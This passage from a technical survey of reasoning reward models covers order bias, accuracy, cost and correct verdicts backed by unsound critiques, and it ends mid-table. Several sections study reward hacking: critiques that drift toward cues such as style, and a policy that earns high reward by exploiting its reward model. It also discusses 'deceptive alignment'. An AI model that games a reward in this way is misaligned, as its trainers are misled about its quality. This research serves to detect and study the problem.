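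RRM's prompt tells the model to ignore the order of the answers, but this is evidently not enough to prevent order bias. Training can make the bias worse if the preferred answer usually comes first, because the model can earn a high reward by always choosing the first answer. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* removes this incentive by randomising the order, and its reward model was much less sensitive to order.

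However, random order may not correct a strong existing bias toward one position. All the rollouts in an ordinary GRPO group have the answers in the same order, so if the model always chooses the first answer, every group is entirely right or entirely wrong and provides no learning signal.

*J1* (2025), another method for training reasoning reward models with GRPO, adds a reward for consistency. The model receives it only when it chooses the right answer in both orders, so a model that always chooses the first answer never receives it. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) modifies GRPO itself to make judgements more stable when the answers are swapped.

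Developers can also reduce order effects after training. DeepSeek-GRM shuffles the answers before each sample and adds up the scores, so any advantage from position tends to average out. This requires several samples per judgement. BTPO avoids the problem by reading one answer at a time, but its critiques can't compare the two answers directly.

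## How accurate label-trained reasoning models are

Training on binary labels usually makes a reasoning reward model a few points more accurate than the language model it started from, and the gain is larger if the starting model was a poor judge. Writing an analysis before the verdict helps most with mathematics, code and logic, and hardly helps predict which answer ordinary users prefer. Scalar models can reach similar accuracy if trained on far more labels, and they take a fraction of a second per judgement, while a reasoning model takes about half a minute.

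### What label training adds to an untrained judge

An untrained judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to compare two answers. Three papers report results for such models before and after training on labels alone, so each comparison keeps the base model and its size fixed. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 164,000 pairs for *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*. *EnGRICH*, from October 2026, reports results for Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-12B after training on 60,000 pairs. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B for *R-Align*.

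| Base model | Benchmarks | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 | 52.1 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 7 | 62.9 | 65.9 |
| Gemma3-12B | 7 | 63.1 | 67.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3 | 72.6 | 75.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 3 | 75.7 | 76.4 |

The papers use different benchmarks and scoring rules, so the averages are comparable only within a paper. With label-only training, the weakest judge gained about nine points and the strongest less than one. These gains may be slightly too low, because each paper used label-only training as a baseline for its own method, which gave the researchers little reason to tune it carefully. The choice of training algorithm made little difference. The *EnGRICH* figures in the table are for GRPO, and DPO reached 65.8 with Qwen3-4B and 66.9 with Gemma3-12B.

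The averages combine benchmarks with very different gains. In *EnGRICH*, RewardBench 2 scores rose by 9.9 points for Qwen3-4B and 11.5 for Gemma3-12B, but the average of the other six benchmarks rose by only 1.9 and 3.1. Lai and colleagues' 8B model improved from 82.7% to 89.2% on RewardBench 2 but stayed at 72.9% on HelpSteer3. Their 14B model went from 87.9% to 88.1% on RewardBench 2 and from 74.1% to 75.5% on HelpSteer3. HelpSteer3 has only about 2,000 validation pairs, so each score has a standard error of about one point, and the 14B model's gain on it could be due to chance.

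A plausible reason for the difference is that most rejected answers in RewardBench 2 are wrong, whereas many in HelpSteer3 are only less helpful. Both papers' training data included mathematics and code pairs in which one answer contains an error, so the models may have learned from the labels to look for errors.

Training on labels helped less with judging creative writing. On LitBench, a benchmark for this, Qwen3-4B gained 0.6 points and Gemma3-12B lost 0.4, although their training data included LitBench's own training pairs. The weaker DeepSeek model improved from 54.2% to 65.4%, but that only brought it to about where the other two were before training.

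The choice of base model can matter as much as the labels. In Wang and colleagues' tests, another DeepSeek model of similar size, derived from Llama instead of Qwen, averaged 57.6 without label training. RM-R1-7B, which was trained on labels but started from the weaker Qwen version, also averaged 57.6. Lai and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B without label training scored within 0.6 points of RRM-32B, an older label-trained model more than twice its size, on all three of their benchmarks.

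Which pairs a model trains on also matters, and more pairs are not always better. Three label-trained models started from the same 7B DeepSeek model. RRM used over six times as many pairs as RM-R1 but averaged only 59.0, compared with 57.6 for RM-R1. Wang and colleagues' own label-only model averaged 61.6 with fewer than half as many pairs as RRM. The three training methods also differed, so the data may not explain all of the differences in score.

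### Scalar and reasoning models on the same benchmarks

Wang and colleagues also tested several scalar models. The table shows each model's average over their seven benchmarks, its score on RewardBench 2, and its average over the three writing benchmarks.

| Model | Type | All seven | RewardBench 2 | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Untrained judge | 52.1 | 30.5 | 53.1 |
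| RM-R1-7B | Reasoning | 57.6 | 46.8 | 54.0 |
| RRM-7B | Reasoning | 59.0 | 50.8 | 53.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-8B | Scalar | 68.7 | 79.1 | 58.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Untrained judge | 66.7 | 61.5 | 62.4 |
| RM-R1-32B | Reasoning | 70.4 | 72.6 | 64.3 |
| RRM-32B | Reasoning | 70.1 | 73.4 | 63.0 |
| INF-ORM-70B | Scalar | 71.8 | 80.7 | 63.6 |

The 8B Skywork model beat both 7B reasoning models by about ten points, and on RewardBench 2 it also beat both 32B ones. None of these specialised models matched GPT-5 (August 2025), which averaged 74.6 when used as a judge without further training.

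The order is reversed on other benchmarks, where RM-R1-32B scores higher than the 8B Skywork model. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists RM-R1-32B at 83.9% and the Skywork model at 70.1% on RM-Bench, and at 78.8% and 62.5% respectively on JudgeBench.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of reasoning. RM-R1-32B is four times the size of the Skywork model, starts from a different base model already trained to reason at length, and learned from different preference pairs as well as critiques by stronger models. The scores are also uncertain. RRM-32B scores 73.1% on RM-Bench in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* but 84.0% in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*. When Lai and colleagues split each RewardBench 2 prompt into three separate pairs, the two 32B versions of RM-R1 scored 84.2% and 87.1%, compared with 72.6% in the table.

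### Whether reasoning models benefit more from size

Wang and colleagues conclude from their table that reasoning models improve more with size than scalar ones. RM-R1 gained 12.8 points between 7B and 32B, while the 70B scalar model was only 3.2 points ahead of the 8B one. But the untrained DeepSeek judge gained 14.6 points between the same sizes as RM-R1, so the improvement came from the base model, and label training added less at 32B than at 7B. The two scalar models also came from different developers, who used different data.

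Comparing models from a single family is fairer. Going from the 4B to the 8B version of Qwen3 raised the average score over RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench from 81.5 to 84.2 for the reasoning model in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, and from 81.4 to 83.2 for Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar model. The reasoning model still gained more, but only by 0.9 points.

### Reasoning with the base model and labels held fixed

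*Fast-Slow Thinking RM* comes closest to isolating the effect of a written analysis. The researchers trained Qwen3 models on 20,000 labelled pairs in two ways. In the fast mode, the model outputs A or B immediately after reading both answers, and a Bradley–Terry loss raises the probability of the right letter relative to the wrong one. In the slow mode, the model writes an analysis before its verdict and is trained using GRPO with a reward for matching the label.

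The table gives results for the 8B model. The last row adds the scalar Skywork-Reward-V2, which has the same base model but, according to *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, was trained on about 20 million annotations.

| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast mode only | 87.8 | 80.1 | 64.4 |
| Slow mode only | 87.6 | 83.4 | 70.7 |
| Fast mode, then slow mode, with a written analysis | 91.9 | 88.2 | 72.4 |
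| Scalar model, about 1,000 times as many labels | 93.7 | 82.6 | 73.4 |

When the fast mode, which gives an immediate verdict, and the slow mode, which reasons first, were trained separately, reasoning added nothing on RewardBench, 3.3 points on RM-Bench and 6.3 on JudgeBench. Training the fast mode first improved the slow mode further. Extra training alone doesn't explain this gain, because the model's immediate verdicts barely changed after the second stage. The first stage also made training more reliable. Without it, the 4B model scored only 55.1% on JudgeBench because it often failed to reach a verdict.

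With enough labels, the scalar model caught up with the reasoning model on two of the three benchmarks. It remained 5.6 points behind on RM-Bench, but its average of 83.2 was one point below the reasoning model's 84.2. The older Skywork scalar model, with a Llama base and far fewer labels, averaged 76.0, so the changes in base model and data together raised the scalar average by more than seven points.

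The fast mode differs slightly from a scalar model because it processes both answers at once, which may be an advantage. On RM-Bench's hard comparisons, which test resistance to style, the fast 8B model scored 81.5%, compared with 46.6% for the older Skywork model. A reward model can therefore learn to resist style without writing an analysis, although the newer base model may explain some of the difference.

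The experiments by Mahan and colleagues and by Feng and colleagues, described earlier, compared reasoning models with a true scalar model trained from the same base on the same labels. They found smaller gains from reasoning than *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* did, but the gain from Feng and colleagues' BTPO was also largest in mathematics, where a model can check an answer by working through it.

### Where a written analysis helps

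If reasoning helps by letting a model check answers, the gains should be concentrated in mathematics and code. The table has two comparisons for testing this. The first is between the older 8B Skywork model and RM-R1-32B, which differ in almost every respect. The second is between the two modes of the 8B model from *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* after both training stages.

| Domain | Skywork-Reward-8B | RM-R1-32B | Qwen3-8B, fast | Qwen3-8B, slow |
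|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench: mathematics | 60.6 | 91.8 | 75.7 | 89.4 |
| RM-Bench: code | 54.5 | 74.1 | 64.9 | 75.8 |
| RM-Bench: chat | 69.5 | 74.2 | 82.7 | 83.9 |
| RM-Bench: safety | 95.7 | 95.4 | 93.1 | 94.5 |
| JudgeBench: reasoning | 64.3 | 80.6 | 58.6 | 77.6 |
| JudgeBench: code | 50.0 | 70.5 | 67.9 | 81.0 |
| JudgeBench: mathematics | 76.8 | 88.1 | 78.4 | 82.1 |
| JudgeBench: knowledge | 59.1 | 76.0 | 62.6 | 61.9 |

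Both comparisons show large gains in mathematics, code and logical reasoning, and little change in safety. Their results differ on knowledge, where RM-R1-32B is 17 points ahead of the scalar model but the Qwen3 model does slightly worse with an analysis than without one. Model size probably explains the difference, because a 32B model stores more facts than an 8B one. Every knowledge question in JudgeBench has a correct answer, but a model that never learned the relevant fact can't work it out by writing more. The gain from writing an analysis therefore depends on whether the model can find the error by working through the answer.

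Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, found the same pattern in untrained judges. They ran Qwen3 models of three sizes with reasoning switched on and off, so each comparison used the same model. Reasoning helped most in mathematics and code, while accuracy in safety and knowledge improved little and sometimes got worse. When reasoning hurt accuracy, the model had often brought in considerations irrelevant to the question. Larger models gained less because their judgements without reasoning were already better.

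RM-Bench's chat questions are a poor test of taste because the worse answer may contain a factual error, as in the Schrödinger's cat example. PPE-Preference, which records the votes of ordinary users, is a better test. Lai and colleagues used it to test DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-4B, each with and without extended thinking. None had been trained on preference labels to act as a judge. Thinking changed their accuracy by -1.9 to +1.1 points, and the average change was close to zero. Every judge in the paper scored between 60% and 70%, partly because the votes are noisy.

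Size again explains most of the difference on the writing benchmarks, where RM-R1-32B averaged 64.3 and the 8B Skywork model 58.9. The untrained 32B judge already scored 62.4, so label training added less than two points. The 7B reasoning models did worse than the Skywork model, and the 70B scalar model came within a point of RM-R1-32B. But the untrained judges also reason before they answer, so this comparison doesn't show how a 32B scalar model would perform.

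*EnGRICH* reports an even clearer contrast between UltraRM-13B, an older scalar model, and RM-R1-14B. UltraRM scored 69.8% on LitBench, ahead of RM-R1 at 65.1%, but only 57.2% on RM-Bench, 24 points behind RM-R1. The two models have different bases and training data, but a general weakness in UltraRM can't explain why it leads on stories and trails so far on errors.

### The cost of each judgement

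Reward models take much longer to give a verdict when they also write an analysis. In *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, the 8B model took 0.12 seconds for an immediate verdict and 27 seconds for one with an analysis, about 230 times as long. The 4B model took 0.05 and 21 seconds.

In reinforcement learning, RRM made 32 comparisons for each group of eight answers. At the 8B model's speed, making them one at a time would take 14 minutes with analyses and under four seconds without them. Running comparisons in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't remove the computation.

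Zhang and colleagues counted tokens instead of measuring time. With reasoning on, Qwen3-4B used 3.4 times as many tokens on a safety dataset and 11.2 times as many on general instructions. These ratios are much lower than 230, presumably because the model wrote more than a single letter even with reasoning off.

Many pairs don't need an analysis, so developers can save some of this computation by having the model write one only when needed. The hybrid version of the model in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* always starts with an immediate verdict. It then writes an analysis only when two measures of confidence are both low: the gap between the probabilities of A and B, and a measure of how little probability goes to irrelevant tokens. At 8B, 39% of judgements ended with the immediate verdict. The hybrid averaged 84.3, against 84.2 when the model always wrote an analysis, and used 22.5% fewer tokens.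 The saving was only 6% on JudgeBench, where the model was rarely confident.

Zhang and colleagues instead train a small separate network to decide from the prompt and the two answers whether reasoning is worth the extra compute. On data like its training data, this was as accurate as always reasoning and used about half the compute.

Choosing better between immediate verdicts and analyses could also improve accuracy, because an analysis sometimes turns a right verdict into a wrong one. On JudgeBench, the 8B model's analyses corrected a wrong immediate verdict in 25.7% of cases and overturned a right one in 18.1%. A perfect choice between the two modes would have given 90.3% accuracy, compared with 73.0% for the hybrid.

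## Correct verdicts with unsound critiques

A reasoning reward model can choose the better answer for a bad reason. A verdict has only two values, so a model that guesses earns the reward half the time. In two studies that used HelpSteer3, between a third and three-fifths of label-trained models' correct verdicts came with critiques that missed the main reason for the preference. Training on labels alone can increase this share even as accuracy improves. There is less evidence on whether unsound critiques lead to worse policies.

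### Why a right verdict is weak evidence

A critique is sound if it gives a true reason that matters enough to settle the comparison. For the Euro 2024 pair, one rollout might prefer the Spain answer because it names the right winner, and another because it sounds more confident. Both verdicts match the label, so both rollouts earn the full outcome reward.

Suppose 40% of a reward model's critiques are sound and lead to the right verdict 95% of the time. The other 60% are unsound, and their verdicts are coin flips. Out of 100 rollouts, 38 are sound and right, and 30 are unsound and right. This means that 30 of the 68 rewarded rollouts, or 44%, are unsound. In general, if a share $s$ of critiques is sound, and sound and unsound critiques reach the right verdict with probabilities $a$ and $g$, then

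$$P(\text{unsound} \mid \text{right}) = \frac{(1-s)\,g}{s\,a + (1-s)\,g}$$

On math problems with free-form answers, a model that reasons badly has almost no chance of reaching the right number. If that chance is 1% and everything else stays the same, under 2% of the rewarded rollouts contain unsound reasoning.

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang and colleagues found that models very rarely reached a correct answer through an invalid solution on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, but often gave correct verdicts with flawed critiques on HelpSteer3. To avoid rewarding correct answers reached through flawed reasoning, developers who train models on mathematics often remove multiple-choice questions or rewrite them as open ones, but a comparison of two answers can't be rewritten that way.

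Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, express the problem as an equation. If a right verdict earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward for a pair with label $l$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \sum_{c} \pi(c, l \mid x, y_a, y_b) = \pi(l \mid x, y_a, y_b)$$

where the sum runs over every critique $c$ the model might write. The critiques disappear from the result. Two reward models with the same chance of a right verdict earn the same average reward, however different their critiques are.

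### When training favours unsound critiques

Guessing alone doesn't make training favour unsound critiques. In the example, sound critiques are rewarded 95% of the time and guesses only 50%, so on average GRPO raises the probability of sound critiques and lowers that of guesses. Correct guesses add noise, which averages out over many rollouts.

The danger comes from cues such as length, formatting or a confident tone, which can predict the label without careful checking. The table holds the share of sound critiques at 40% and their accuracy at 95%, and varies how often the unsound critiques reach the correct verdict. The advantages are averages over large groups of rollouts.

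| Unsound critiques with the right verdict | Share of rewarded rollouts that are unsound | Average advantage, sound critiques | Average advantage, unsound critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | +1.16 | -0.77 |
| 50% | 44% | +0.58 | -0.39 |
| 90% | 59% | +0.11 | -0.07 |
| 97% | 60% | -0.06 | +0.04 |

At 90%, training still favours sound critiques, but only slightly. At 97%, it favours the cue.

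A cue can predict the preference labels better than careful checking does, for several reasons. Annotators may have relied on the cue themselves, in which case it predicts even their mistakes. A small model may be bad at checking, so its attempts to verify a program or a fact often lead to the wrong verdict. A dataset may also contain an accidental cue, such as the formatting token that Chen and colleagues found in every rejected answer from one source.

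### Three ways to measure soundness

Researchers have measured soundness mainly by comparing a model's critique with a reference critique. Three 2026 papers do this with different references and standards.

| | Inconsistency rate | Spurious correctness | Rationale consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Annotators' critiques | A critique that Gemini 3 Pro wrote from annotators' reviews or from the label | Separate points that GPT-5 extracted from annotators' reasons |
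| Checker | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3 Plus |
| What the checker looks for | A match between the main arguments of the two critiques | The factor that decided the reference judgement | Each human point among the model's five main reasons |
| Pairs included | Those with correct verdicts | Those with correct verdicts | All |
| Better score | Lower | Lower | Higher |

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang et al.) reports the inconsistency rate, the share of correct verdicts that come with flawed critiques, on the HelpSteer3 validation set. The rate was 44.2% for RM-R1-7B, 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 26.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was checking its own critiques. When a verdict was wrong, the critique was almost always flawed too.

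Lai and colleagues introduced the term spurious correctness in *R-Align* for correct verdicts with unsound reasoning. In their example, a user writes that a presentation went terribly. One answer offers sympathy and practical advice, and the other is clinical and tells the user to practise more. A reward model correctly picks the sympathetic answer, but only because it has a bulleted list. They also count correct verdicts as spurious when they rest on vague claims such as "A is more detailed".

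The label-trained RRM-32B was about as accurate as Qwen3-14B, which had no label training, but it had a much higher rate of spurious correctness (correct verdicts with unsound critiques).

| Test set | Accuracy: RRM-32B | Accuracy: Qwen3-14B | Spurious correctness: RRM-32B | Spurious correctness: Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.7% | 74.1% | 59.0% | 40.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 88.5% | 87.9% | 36.7% | 20.1% |
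| PPE-Preference | 65.1% | 65.2% | 62.4% | 36.9% |

Lai and colleagues calculate a stricter measure, the fidelity score, by multiplying accuracy by the share of correct verdicts that aren't spurious. On HelpSteer3, it is 30.6% for RRM-32B and 44.5% for Qwen3-14B.

Label training does not always produce high rates. RM-R1-Qwen-32B, which was also trained on labels, had a rate of 32.9% on HelpSteer3, while a version of RM-R1 with a different base model had a rate of 50.7%.

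On PPE-Preference, extended thinking hardly changed accuracy, but it lowered spurious correctness from 19.6% to 6.9% for GPT-5, from 14.5% to 8.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 44.8% to 33.7% for Qwen3-4B. For DeepSeek-V3.2, however, spurious correctness rose from 24.0% to 26.2%.

### Rationale consistency and the o3 example

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang and colleagues measure how many of the annotators' reasons a model finds. They took 250 pairs from each of four HelpSteer3 domains and had GPT-5 split the annotators' comments into separate, specific points, leaving out vague ones. Each pair has three to seven points. The model under test lists five reasons in order of importance before its verdict. The checker then matches each human point with at most one of these reasons and scores the match from 0 to 1, so a single broad reason can't count several times. Rationale consistency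 is the average share of human points that the model recovers:

$$\text{RC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{S_k}{n_k}$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs, $S_k$ is the total match score for pair $k$, and $n_k$ is its number of human points.

One pair shows how this differs from accuracy. The user asked for short advertisements for a product called Tips, with the idea of playing a game in advance to relieve stress and a "count limit" of 100. The annotators preferred answer B and made four points:

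- A never mentions the product's name.
- A uses hashtags, which don't suit advertisements.
- A exceeds 100 characters.
- B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose B. o3 found three of the four points, including the fault in the answer it preferred, and scored 75%. o3-mini praised B for its emojis, its clearly labelled options and a heading that read "Under 100 Characters". It didn't check whether either answer kept to the limit, and it scored 0%.

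Across the benchmark, the two models had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Flash likewise matched Gemini 3 Pro on accuracy but recovered far fewer of the annotators' points.

The measure counts the points that a model finds but doesn't penalise false ones, so a list with three good reasons and two invented ones can score as well as one with the same three good reasons and two harmless ones.

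Wang and colleagues call correct verdicts for incorrect reasons "deceptive alignment". Elsewhere in AI safety, the term means that a model strategically pretends to share its developers' goals during training, for example to avoid being changed. Their experiments don't test for pretence. A reward model can learn a shortcut, such as favouring emojis, without having any goals that it plans to conceal.

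### How reliable the measures are

Two people can prefer the same answer for different good reasons, so a sound critique may fail a comparison with a single reference. Lai and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that it matters little in practice, because strong models rarely fail. On HelpSteer3, the failure rate was 11.7% for GPT-5 with thinking and 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking. Even if all of those failures were valid alternatives, valid alternatives would be unlikely to explain most of RRM-32B's 59.0%. But weaker models might more often give valid reasons that differ from the reference. A useful baseline would be how often one annotator's critique passes a comparison with another's.

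The objection is stronger for rationale consistency, where the best of 19 models scored only about 40%. Some of the missing points are probably minor, so a score of 40% doesn't mean 60% of the reasoning is wrong. Differences in score between models, or in one model before and after training, are more informative than the score itself.

Rates from different studies are not comparable, because they also depend on the standard for a match. Gemini 2.5 Pro had flawed critiques behind 26.1% of its correct HelpSteer3 verdicts in one study and 12.4% in the other. *R-Align* checks whether a critique names the deciding factor, while the checker for the inconsistency rate also penalizes extra arguments. If the reference contains one fatal error, and a critique finds it but adds two other main arguments, only one of the critique's three arguments matches. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its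 arguments that match with the share of reference arguments it covers, is then 0.5. When Wang and colleagues use this score in training, a critique counts as sound only if it scores above 0.5, so this one would fail.

The checkers are language models and make mistakes, but small tests against human judgements were encouraging. Wang and colleagues labelled 49 critiques by hand, and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with 92% of these labels when it compared main arguments with the human critique. Without a human critique, it agreed with 73%, and GPT-5 mini with 49%. Lai and colleagues had people check 53 critiques by Qwen3-14B, and Gemini 3 Pro's decisions matched the human ones with an F1 score of 0.90. Errors of this size could shift a rate by several points, but are unlikely to explain the whole 19-point difference between RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B.

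Wang and colleagues replaced Qwen3 Plus with DeepSeek-R1 as the checker for rationale consistency and got almost identical scores. The scores therefore don't depend on errors specific to one checker, though both checkers could share an error. They also tested models on 207 creative-writing pairs with reasons from different annotators, and the models' ranking stayed similar (rank correlation 0.85).

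Machine-written references are a more serious weakness. For RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference, Gemini 3 Pro was given only the label and had to explain why the preferred answer was better. It was instructed to cite minor factors such as tone or formatting if it found no important difference. Some votes in PPE-Preference are close to arbitrary, so Gemini may have invented reasons the voters never had. The HelpSteer3 references are better because Gemini combined the reviews of up to three annotators and had to accept their findings. Gemini 3 Pro's own rate of 5.6% on HelpSteer3, the lowest of any model, means little because it also wrote the references and checked the critiques.

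Sun and colleagues note that matching a reference can also be too lenient, because a critique can resemble the reference and still contain unsupported claims. In a test that needs no reference, they slightly edited one answer to change an important issue, such as an error, and checked whether the critique changed with it. In 34.0% of 1,000 edited pairs, a Llama model without their training method repeated a claim that the edit had made false. The rate for a Qwen model was 30.5%. Strict comparison with references therefore doesn't fully explain unsound critiques.

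None of these tests shows why a model reached its verdict. A reward model might detect the right error without mentioning it, or write a good critique to justify a choice it made for another reason. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this limit for their method, and it applies to the others too.

### What label training does to critiques

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang and colleagues found that rationale consistency fell during training on labels alone, from 25.1% to 21.1% on HelpSteer3 and from 23.9% to 16.8% on creative writing.

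They also had DeepSeek-R1 check each reason for seven kinds of flaw. One-sided praise, which commends one answer without comparing it to the other, increased the most, from 17.8% of reasons to 62.0%. Reasons based only on style and claims that nobody could check against the answers also became more common. The increase in one-sided praise shows that the model was writing fewer real comparisons. It doesn't mean that 62% of the reasons were false, because one-sided praise can be true.

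Wang and colleagues argue that the model replaces checking evidence with easier cues because checking takes effort but adds little to the reward. Early in training, a critique might locate a specific error in a program, while later it might say only that "the code has a logical error". This change can't be detected from the outcome reward, which rose almost identically in a second model trained with an additional critique reward, even though the quality of the two models' critiques diverged.

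Wang and colleagues report a similar pattern in the wording of critiques in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*. On HelpSteer3, their label-trained model used 1,633 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 4,436 for a model that also had a critique reward. The label-trained model used general praise such as "comprehensive" and "clear" more often, and words such as "incorrect" and "unusable" less often. But the comparison doesn't include an untrained model, so the difference may come from the critique reward widening the vocabulary rather than label training narrowing it.

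Two other studies measured spurious correctness before and after label-only training. Lai and colleagues started from general-purpose Qwen3 models, while *RightDiff* started from a Qwen3 model already trained on a stronger model's structured critiques.

| Starting model | Test set | Accuracy, before and after | Spurious correctness, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | HelpSteer3 | 74.1% → 75.5% | 40.0% → 46.9% |
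| Qwen3-14B | RewardBench 2 | 87.9% → 88.1% | 20.1% → 29.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | PPE-Preference | 65.2% → 65.7% | 36.9% → 45.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | HelpSteer3 | 72.9% → 72.9% | 45.8% → 44.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | RewardBench 2 | 82.7% → 89.2% | 24.6% → 25.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | PPE-Preference | 62.2% → 63.7% | 45.2% → 47.4% |
| *RightDiff* starting model | HelpSteer3 | 74.5% → 75.1% | 10.8% → 22.5% |

The 14B model became slightly more accurate on every test set, but its critiques became clearly worse. On HelpSteer3, the share of pairs with a right verdict and a sound critique fell from 44.5% to 40.1%. The 8B model doesn't show the same decline. Its spurious correctness fell slightly on HelpSteer3 and rose by only one or two points elsewhere. On RewardBench 2, its share of right verdicts with sound critiques rose from 62.4% to 66.1%.

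After training, the two models had similar rates on all three test sets, so the 14B model had lost most of its initial advantage. This may be because it started with more careful checking, which the outcome reward did nothing to preserve, while the 8B model had less to lose. With only two models, this explanation is a guess.

The model in *RightDiff* fits that explanation, since it began with the soundest critiques and its rate of spurious correctness doubled. The share of important reference points that it found fell from 68.3% to 54.1%. Its low starting rate of spurious correctness may partly reflect the references, which came from Qwen3.7-Max, a relative of the model that wrote its training critiques. But the references were the same before and after training, so they can't explain the increase.

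In a related test with an 8B model, label-only training raised accuracy on the original RewardBench from 84.2% to 85.4% but lowered it from 73.5% to 71.8% on RM-Bench, which tests whether a model can resist being swayed by style. Relying on easy cues may therefore lower accuracy on tests where those cues are misleading, even if it helps on others.

### What happens to the policy

When a reward model trains a policy, only its verdicts affect the reward, so an unsound critique matters only as a sign of how the reward model will judge new answers. For example, if it chooses sympathetic answers because they happen to contain lists, the policy can get a high reward by adding lists without being any more sympathetic.

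Lai and colleagues tested this by training the same Qwen3-8B policy with either RRM-32B or Qwen3-14B as the reward model. For each prompt, the reward model compared the policy's answer with a fixed answer from another model. The reward was 1 if the reward model preferred the policy's answer and -1 otherwise. The policy's answer also got -1 if it exceeded the fixed answer's length by more than a set limit, which ranged from 60% for short answers to 40% for long ones.

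The two reward models had almost equal accuracy, and both policies earned steadily higher rewards during training. With Qwen3-14B as the reward model, the policy's average score on eight benchmarks rose from 53.9 to 59.1, but with RRM-32B the average collapsed. The length limit makes it unlikely that long answers alone caused the collapse.

Spurious correctness is a plausible cause, but the two reward models also differ in base model, size and training data. The 7B version of RRM was extremely sensitive to the order of the answers, and RRM-32B may be sensitive to it too. If RRM-32B often chose an answer because of its position, the policy would have received a very noisy reward.

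Lai and colleagues measured how well reward models' benchmark scores correlated with the average results of the policies trained with them. On HelpSteer3, the correlation was 0.37 for plain accuracy and 0.95 for the fidelity score, which also requires a sound critique. The corresponding correlations were 0.38 and 0.92 on RewardBench 2, and 0.22 and 0.96 on PPE-Preference.

These correlations cover only seven reward models: RRM-32B and six versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. RRM-32B is unusual because it has high accuracy but yields a poor policy, and one such case can dominate a sample this small. Without it, the correlations on HelpSteer3 become 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for the fidelity score. The fidelity score remains the better predictor on all three test sets, but by a much smaller margin.

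Comparing the untrained and label-trained versions of Qwen3 tests more directly whether the decline in critique quality harms policies, because the two reward models in each pair share a base and differ only in label training.

| Reward model | Fidelity score on HelpSteer3 | Policy's average on eight benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 39.5% | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, after label training | 40.4% | 57.6 |
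| Qwen3-14B | 44.5% | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, after label training | 40.1% | 59.4 |

Label training made the critiques worse at 14B, but the policy did slightly better. At 8B, the critiques barely changed and the policy did slightly worse. Differences of half a point or less between single training runs could easily be due to chance, so this experiment doesn't show that worse critiques harmed the policy. Scores on individual benchmarks changed more, and in opposite directions. With the label-trained 8B reward model instead of the untrained one, the policy's score rose from 46.6 to 53.1 on Arena-Hard v2 but fell from 64.8 to 58.3 on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition.

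## Getting critiques, rubrics and scores from binary labels alone

Developers can train reward models to write critiques, choose evaluation criteria and score single answers without collecting more feedback from people. A language model generates the critiques, criteria and scores, and the binary label shows only whether they fit the labelled choice or lead to it. Reward models trained this way often beat scalar models trained on the same pairs, especially at spotting errors. But their critiques can give reasons the annotators never had, and the labels give their scores little meaning beyond ranking two answers to the same prompt.

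### Critiques that explain a known label

If a dataset records only that people preferred the Spain answer, a language model can read that label and write a reason for it. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *GRAM-R²*, trained a model to do this and used its critiques to train a reward model:

1. A Qwen3-14B model learns to explain labels from about 40,500 HelpSteer3 pairs, for which annotators wrote their reasons. It reads the prompt, both answers and the label, and learns to reproduce the reasons.
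2. This explaining model writes four critiques for each of a million pairs that have only labels, and a formula picks one of the four.
3. A reward model built from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model learns to write the chosen critique followed by the label, without seeing the label first.
4. The reward model predicts labels for new data from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. The explaining model adds critiques, and the reward model trains on the result. Each of three rounds adds the 500,000 examples with the most confident predictions.
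5. The reward model trains briefly on the human critiques in HelpSteer3.

The method needs no new human feedback, but steps 1 and 5 use existing human critiques, so it doesn't learn from binary labels alone.

The formula in step 2 favours critiques that are specific to the pair. If $d$ stands for the prompt and both answers, $l$ for the label and $\pi$ for the explaining model's probability, the score of a critique $c$ is

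$$\text{Score}(c) = -\frac{\log \pi(c \mid d, l)}{\log \pi(c)}$$

Suppose a critique about the winner of Euro 2024 has a log-probability of -60 given the pair and -120 without it, which gives a score of -0.5. The stock phrase "Answer A is clearer and more detailed" might have log-probabilities of -20 and -25, which give a lower score of -0.8. The formula therefore filters out generic praise, but it can score a false claim about the pair as highly as a true one.

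The table compares reward models built from the same Llama model.

| Training | RM-Bench accuracy |
|---|---|
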